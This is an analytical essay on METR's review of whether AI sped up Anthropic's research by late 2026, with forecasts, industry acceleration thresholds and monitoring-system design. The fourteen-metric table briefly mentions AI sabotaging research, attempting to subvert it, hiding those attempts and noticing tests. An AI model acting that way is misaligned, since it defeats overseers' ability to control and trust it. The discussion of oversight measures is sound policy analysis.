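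Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most employees. That date matters more than the public release date, because a model can help with research for months before outsiders hear of it, and some models are never released.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates behind this judgment vary a good deal:

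| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval around 1.9 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the spacing of the scale. METR said that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. If the true value is 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

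Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it was. In METR's chart, AECI rises by about 29 points a year after the break, so a speedup factor of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before it. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year, and a few slow months pulled the average down, the speedup over that pace would be a factor of 1.6.

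The finding applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a person can grade. AP (2026) made a broader claim, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A model can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers while a researcher's hardest decision, what to try next, stays about as hard as before.

METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take so long that some experiments never happened, and that with AI help people now tested far more of their ideas. METR mostly describes AI helping people in this way, though staff also reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

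### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting details that could help other developers speed up.

Readers can see the AECI chart, where some unreleased models have labels such as "Model 2". However, they cannot see METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks or, as Cotra points out, its reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that something other than AI best explained the speedup, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

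These redactions did not alter METR's conclusions, but METR wrote that they leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

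Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

### More computing power or more staff

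METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Training compute did grow, but the old trend already included growth at the old rate, so compute could have steepened the trend only by growing faster.

Ruling out larger training runs as the cause does not rule out more experiments, because a company can speed up its research by giving more chips to small trials while its main training runs grow as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the evidence as showing that labor growth had sped up but compute growth in general had not. If so, this is evidence against the view that research can go no faster than its supply of chips grows, though compute could still limit research later.

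Hiring is harder to dismiss, because two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes brought it up. One called it probably the biggest factor and the other put it among the top two. As with compute, only hiring above the old trend counts. Suppose Anthropic had been growing its research staff 1.5-fold a year and then doubled it in a year. It would end that year with a third more researchers than the old trend implied. If research speed rises with the square root of labor, and a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, then

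√1.33 × 2/3 + 1/3 ≈ 1.10

so progress would be about 10 percent faster. That is a small part of a doubling. The calculation treats all researchers as equal, however, and a handful of exceptional hires could matter far more than the headcount suggests.

### A jump from a larger model

Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. A bigger model can raise the index once without changing the pace of research. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, with a jump at Mythos Preview and the same trend before and after, but argues that the internal models rule it out. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

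A jump and a slope change can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. With the mid-sized Sonnet models excluded, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fit the data quite well. Moving the change to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, made the new slope 1.69 times as steep as the earlier one.

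If these fits are right, the larger model explains some of METR's 1.9, but most of the acceleration remains. They are much weaker evidence than a planned test, because dprkay chose the models and the dates after seeing the chart. Allowing for a jump also roughly doubles the uncertainty of the new slope, and the AECI scores already have wide error bars. dprkay admits that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

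With the Mythos models also left out, the remaining models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the larger Mythos models. That difference cannot last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was partly using Mythos models to train the smaller ones, a technique called distillation, which would let them catch up for a while. If so, the slope for all the models together includes some progress that will end once the smaller models have caught up.

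dprkay's own conclusion is that Anthropic had indeed reached about twice its old pace by October, but that for much of 2026 the figure was more like 1.5. A single straight line fitted to the whole year would hide such a change.

### A late gain from reasoning training

Perhaps the most awkward challenge to METR came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) after the assessment. The ECI sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist argues that splitting the data by company shows the acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but do show one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

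The slopes for OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled once, about a year apart. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's break, because agents were then too weak to do much research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, with large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic later.

This would also explain why the speedup shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. Suppose company A goes from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024, and company B goes from 9 to 18 in 2025. While A leads, the best score rises by 14 points a year, and after B overtakes it the best score rises by 18. Each company has doubled its pace, but the second break in the combined record is only

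18 / 14 ≈ 1.3

even though AI agents did nothing in this example.

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of the required size. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from 15 to 29 points a year at its break, which added 14 points in the first year. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, a 22-point gain after the first stage of training would exceed that.

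The timing does not perfectly fit nostalgebraist's account, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, came out in February 2025, eight months before Anthropic's break. For the account to hold, Anthropic must have had the technique early but scaled it up late. That is plausible, and METR saw the reinforcement learning figures that would confirm or refute it, but readers cannot see them.

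METR's view is partly compatible with this account, since METR also thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since. On METR's view, the help from AI would have to have grown as the original cause faded, at about the rate needed to keep the trend fairly straight. nostalgebraist's explanation is simpler because it only requires the gain from reinforcement learning to last, as it did at OpenAI, where the faster pace continued into 2026. But it also requires that an eightfold rise in merged code did little to improve the models.

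Davidson points out that doubting AI's role is not entirely reassuring. If the faster progress did not come from more research effort, each unit of effort must now produce more capability. AI that later automates research would then have a larger effect, because the effort it adds would also be more productive.

### What would identify the cause

The most useful comparison would be with a company that had scaled up reinforcement learning as Anthropic did but barely used agents. Any speedup there would show the effect of reinforcement learning alone, and subtracting it from Anthropic's speedup would give a fair estimate of the effect of AI help. No leading company fits this description, since they all adopted agents within months of one another.

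An alternative measure is pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning cannot affect this measure because it is taken before reinforcement learning begins. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of 13 of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an internal model, and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

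Late reinforcement learning cannot explain that break, but causes other than AI agents still could. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep fall in loss is mostly a delayed catch-up and should soon flatten.

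OpenAI's capability scores did not break from trend when its loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so outsiders can compare the two measures at both companies. If the capability index bends while loss stays on trend, that suggests the cause lies in later training. If both bend, the cause is probably broader.

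The dates when staff gained access to each model provide a separate test. If a model speeds up research, its successors should improve faster, but only after a delay. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to appear in a finished model. Much of the research behind the October 2025 models would then date from that spring and summer, when Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from AI at about 1.5-fold, so AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration. The October 2026 models draw on research from months when staff merged six to eight times as much code as before, so the timing is no longer evidence against AI as a cause.

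Analysts could sharpen the estimate by controlling for compute. They could measure how much less computing power the latest methods need to reach a given score than last year's methods did, and check whether such savings now come faster per researcher and per chip. This would remove the effects of hiring and hardware, but it would not show whether any remaining speedup came from AI help, a run of good ideas, or a new field such as reinforcement learning that still has easy discoveries left.

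Comparing teams might separate AI's effect from other causes. If AI is the cause, the teams that rely on it most should have sped up most, a pattern that medical researchers call dose-response. Analysts would have to compare changes in each team's pace rather than its level. With 12 teams, the correlation between AI use and speedup would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the comparison would detect only a strong relationship. Teams also share tools and models, so a team that uses little AI can benefit from the work of one that uses a lot, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

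### The labor needed to double progress

A doubling caused by AI also has implications for how much faster people must be working. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence, worked them out as a consistency check. If growing training compute supplied a share c of the old progress and keeps growing as before, then for overall progress to be A times as fast, progress in methods must be

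(A − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast. For a doubling, this is 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Better methods also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research speed rises with the square root of labor. The required labor uplift is then the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9. With c at a third, the same steps give the following for the range that METR considers plausible:

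| AI-driven pace of progress | Speedup in methods | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up easy ideas faster. This adjustment can be large. Suppose the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year and computing power threefold, and that this growth had been just enough to keep the old pace steady. For methods to keep improving 2.5 times as fast, these inputs must grow 2.5 times as fast. If hiring and compute stay on their old trends, AI has to supply all the additional growth, so labor uplift must double about 3.4 times a year, or grow 1.8-fold every three months. An uplift of 6.3 in July would have to reach 11 by October.

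Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. In October they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The average in March was 4, so their answers had been growing at a rate of 2.7 doublings a year. Cotra finds the agreement between 10 and 12 surprisingly good.

The votes are weak confirmation because the table covers uplifts from 2 to 16, and few polls of enthusiastic staff would give a result outside that range. METR treated the votes as very loose evidence, and they are as ambiguous as the March poll about what "working faster" means.

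Kwa's estimate from merged code is a better independent check, and it is lower. An uplift of 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026 would make progress about 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's assumptions. The uplift would have had to more than double in about five months for AI alone to have doubled the pace by October. This is possible, since new models were released during that time, but no published code count covers the period.

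### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

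They call METR's report the single biggest reason for the change. From METR's doubling, 80 percent of which it attributes to AI, they estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. On a log scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Such a speedup was very unlikely under their August model, with less than a 4 percent chance by November 2026 even in Kokotajlo's version. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

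One of their new methods keeps only the runs of the August model in which, by November 2026, AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The median date in these runs is February 2027. The method discards all other runs, which treats METR's estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3.

A forecaster who trusted the August model would discount a result that the model considered so improbable. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the true figure was at least 1.7 as it was if the figure was lower. A prior probability of 4 percent then rises to

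0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%

and the lower figure is still the better bet. The forecasters could reasonably answer that their model was simply wrong, and they list several ways in which it might have been. But a model that failed so badly in August is also a shaky basis for a date in February. When they added a further condition, that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because AI help then grows more slowly than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

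Many people outside this group also revised their forecasts after the report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were all responding to the same report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in it. Davidson also came to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but was less convinced than the AI Futures Project that progress would then keep accelerating.

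Two of the project's other methods do not need METR's estimate of the overall speedup. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating the staff's own estimates of labor uplift gives mid-2028. Without METR's figure, the forecast date would slip from February 2027 by several months to a year and a half, but would still be earlier than Kokotajlo's forecast in August. Both methods depend on figures Anthropic produced about itself, one set graded by Claude and the other reported by its staff.

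## Thresholds and the design of a monitoring system

Forecasters can revise a predicted date whenever new evidence arrives, but an AI company has to decide when signs of acceleration are strong enough that it should change how it works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold in advance. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold, about three months after saying publicly that it had not.

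### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under it, the company can meet its threshold for automated research with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, is close to that. It can also meet the threshold by doubling its pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out what this involves:

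- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as both its fastest extended progress without significant AI help and the pace it would expect without such help.
- AI automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic can look up only one baseline, its fastest past pace, and even that depends on how long a fast stretch has to last to count as "extended". METR's chart shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year, which is double the earlier pace if that was 14 points a year but slightly less than double if it was 15. Anthropic can only guess what the pace would have been without AI help. If better reinforcement learning would have produced 20 points a year by itself, doubling would require 40.

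An earlier version of the policy, which Chan and colleagues quote, used AI progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. That baseline was easier to exceed because the pace on Epoch AI's index had already more than doubled when reasoning models arrived.

In the "AI Self-improvement" category of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. This threshold is for labor uplift, so OpenAI has to measure how much more its researchers get done with the model and judge how much a human assistant would have added. Under Redwood Research's constants, if such an assistant doubled a researcher's productivity, capabilities would improve only about 30 percent faster, so a model would probably reach OpenAI's threshold well before Anthropic's.

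Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers "Machine Learning R&D". According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the company recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The summary gives no figure for "significantly". But a company can apply a capability test before the acceleration happens, which is an advantage over a test of pace.

### How Anthropic's threshold worked in practice

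Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

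No available measure can tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate from AECI had a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 was equally uncertain, its standard error on a log scale was

ln(2.8/1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16

while the gap to the threshold was ln(2/1.97) ≈ 0.015, a tenth as large. The chance that the true figure exceeded two would then be about 46 percent, or perhaps a third if the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

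The public wording was still defensible. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15, although METR found it plausible that it had. The threshold also requires more than speed. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to.

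"Less than two" left out a chance of perhaps one in three, or close to one in two, that the figure was two or more. Outsiders learned this only from METR's review of November 5, 113 days after the period ended. A company moving at double its usual pace makes more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

Anthropic's next statements came in the documents for its planned share offering, whose versions Zinner compared:

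- On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

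On November 9, a day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic has good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind research and safeguards based on those trends may come too late. Some outsiders also thought the existing data were enough. On November 6, for example, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

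Keeping a forecast private prevents outsiders from checking it. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts for future models, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, and when it expected it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. It plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but will not commit to following them alone.

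### Fourteen metrics and a ladder

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI policy institute GovAI, chose their fourteen metrics to track oversight of AI research as well as its pace:

| Type | Metrics | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks; tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; misalignment tests; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models may notice that they are being tested |
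| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI's benefit; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role in decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time is not output, defects are hard to define, and AI may hide its attempts |
| Organization | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; its share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Funding, prices and strategy also affect these figures, and practice may differ from written rules |

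Of the fourteen, the fall in computing power needed for a given score is the most direct measure of the pace of progress. But it can mislead when models get larger. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one that used thirty times as much computing power. A company that only scales up its training could therefore record a growing efficiency gain without any new ideas.

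Spending figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a company spends $70 of every $100 of its research budget on computing and chip prices rise by half, computing's share rises to $105 of every $135, or 78 percent, even though AI does no more of the work than before.

Records of how researchers spend their time may be the most underrated item on the list. They would show how the share of time spent coding has changed, which is the figure missing from Kwa's calculation of labor uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest having software classify the activity on researchers' screens. The company would have to address privacy concerns, and the software would miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking about a problem on a walk.

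Even a full set of metrics could fail to give early warning. Chan and colleagues describe a company in which AI does everything except choose the research direction. The automation metrics would be high while progress stayed near its old pace. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Toner and colleagues, who held a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025, partly address this problem with a ladder of research tasks. The ladder runs from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and success there may not be visible until shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how fast models climb the lower rungs.

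They also propose tracking broad abilities, such as handling messy tasks or learning on the job, and signs inside companies, such as hiring patterns and the size of the tasks staff delegate. They mark three indicators as easy to collect and especially valuable: the length of tasks models can complete, the pace at which training methods improve, and researchers' own impressions. The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is also easy to collect.

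However, more data may not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress tend to see each bottleneck as temporary, while people who expect a plateau see each newly automated task as one of the easy ones.

### Perplexity as a single yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

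perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's recent fall in loss of 0.156 a year, if it is in these units, lowers perplexity by about 14 percent a year.

Perplexity is appealing because companies can calculate it for any model without waiting for new benchmarks. Comparing it across companies is harder. They would have to agree on the test text and, because models divide text into tokens differently, on a common unit.

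Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The earlier comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 supports his first objection.

A limit also gives companies close to it a reason to make their models look worse, when they would normally want low perplexity. Such a company could leave text resembling the test out of the first stage of training and add it later, or shift computing power to reinforcement learning, where the measure would not register the gains. These objections are much weaker if the result has no consequences for the company. Companies could publish perplexity next to a capability index, and analysts could compare the two to see which stage of training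 had sped up.

### Design choices

A monitoring system needs rules for collecting and reading its metrics as well as a good list of them. Each rule guards against a different failure:

| Design choice | Failure it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen definitions | A new way of counting looks like growth | Old definitions become less relevant as tools change |
| Overlap periods | Nobody can link the old series to the new one | The link may not hold for earlier years |
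| Analysis plans written in advance | Analysts pick the baseline or date that gives the answer they want | The plan may turn out to be a poor one |
| Unrewarded metrics | People work to the number | Staff may suspect that the number counts anyway |
| Random quality audits | More output hides lower value | A small sample misses rare breakthroughs |
| Small no-AI comparison samples | Staff misjudge how much AI helps them | People get out of practice at working without AI |
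| Outside access | A company publishes only what suits it | Readers may still not see the evidence |

An analysis plan would have been especially useful for Anthropic's threshold. METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty, so anyone who chose the assumptions after seeing the results could have concluded either that the threshold was met or that it wasn't. A plan could have fixed how many months count as "extended" progress, which models to include, and what share of a doubling counts as "substantial". It should also list the alternative analyses the company will publish, in case the main one proves unsuitable.

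Quality audits can produce a false trend because defects take time to be found. Suppose a tenth of AI-written changes contain a defect, and half of the defects are found within three months. Code from three months ago will show a defect rate of 5 percent and code from two years ago nearly 10 percent, so quality will seem to have improved. Chan and colleagues recommend recording when each defect was discovered. An analyst can then compare changes using only the defects found within, say, 90 days of each change.

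A no-AI sample can be small. Suppose a company draws 40 tasks a quarter by lottery, after staff have described them and forecast how long they will take, and has people do them without AI. If each takes eight hours instead of two, this costs 240 extra hours, a little under half of one person's quarter. If actual times scatter around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a log scale, and the company has plenty of AI-assisted tasks for comparison, the 95 percent interval extends in each direction by a factor of

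e^(1.96 × 0.6 / √40) ≈ 1.2

A fourfold speedup would then have an interval from about 3.3 to 4.8. The company would have to make participation a normal part of the job, because METR's volunteers held back the tasks on which AI helped most. The result would measure the speed of the work but not its value.

Outside reviewers' access varies a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR saw far more when it assessed Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Readers who judged the two reviews only by their redactions would therefore trust the one based on less access.

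METR has the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, which is a useful safeguard that reveals no secrets. Toner and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which companies would give detailed figures to a government agency and general ones to the public. But they warn that strict legal requirements could backfire, since companies that now share information informally might start letting their lawyers decide what to release.

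### When to act

Decision theory offers a simple rule for acting on uncertain evidence. Let p be the probability that the acceleration is real, C_false the cost of responding to a false alarm, and C_miss the harm that a response would have prevented if the acceleration is real. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is therefore better when

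**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

A cheap response is worth making on weak evidence, while an expensive one needs strong evidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, a monthly metric came in high for five months running, and the probability of a real change rose faster for an analyst who thought changes were common than for one who thought them rare. With illustrative costs, they would respond as follows:

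| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act above | Month, if changes are common | Month, if changes are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the metrics and logs | 1 | 19 | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Monitor all critical development work | 10 | 40 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Pause the largest training run | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3 | 5 |

Here C_miss is the extra harm that each response prevents beyond what milder responses would prevent. In month 2, when p is 24 percent for the analyst who thinks changes are common, monitoring has an expected loss of 0.76 × 10 = 7.6, less than the 0.24 × 40 = 9.6 expected without it. A pause would have an expected loss of 0.76 × 60 = 45.6, far more than the 9.6 it would be expected to prevent, so the company should not yet pause.

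If a company could respond only by pausing, it would do nothing for the first two months, or for four if it thought changes were rare. With a capability index, where detection can take most of a year, it would wait much longer. A graded response lets the company take smaller steps during that time. An early audit, for example, may reveal a changed definition or a faulty log before the company does anything more drastic.

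The right threshold depends on whose losses count. Suppose a company would lose 60 from an unnecessary pause and 20 from a missed acceleration, but society as a whole would lose 240 from the missed acceleration. Considering only its own losses, the company would pause if the probability of acceleration exceeded 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent. Counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold to 60/(60 + 240), or 20 percent. This is a strong reason to let outsiders help set the threshold as well as check the data.

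The threshold also depends on rivals. If competitors would cause half of the harm anyway, a pause by one company prevents only 120 of the 240, and the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the old policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in binding the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

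Flexible responses work well when detection is slow, but they let a company decide how much to do after it has seen the evidence. A company can limit this by publishing in advance which step it will take at which probability, and what would lead it to reverse each one. With the costs in the table, a one-third to one-half chance that Anthropic had doubled its pace by July 2026 would have justified an audit and full monitoring but not a pause, whether the best estimate was 1.97 or 2.03 times the earlier pace.
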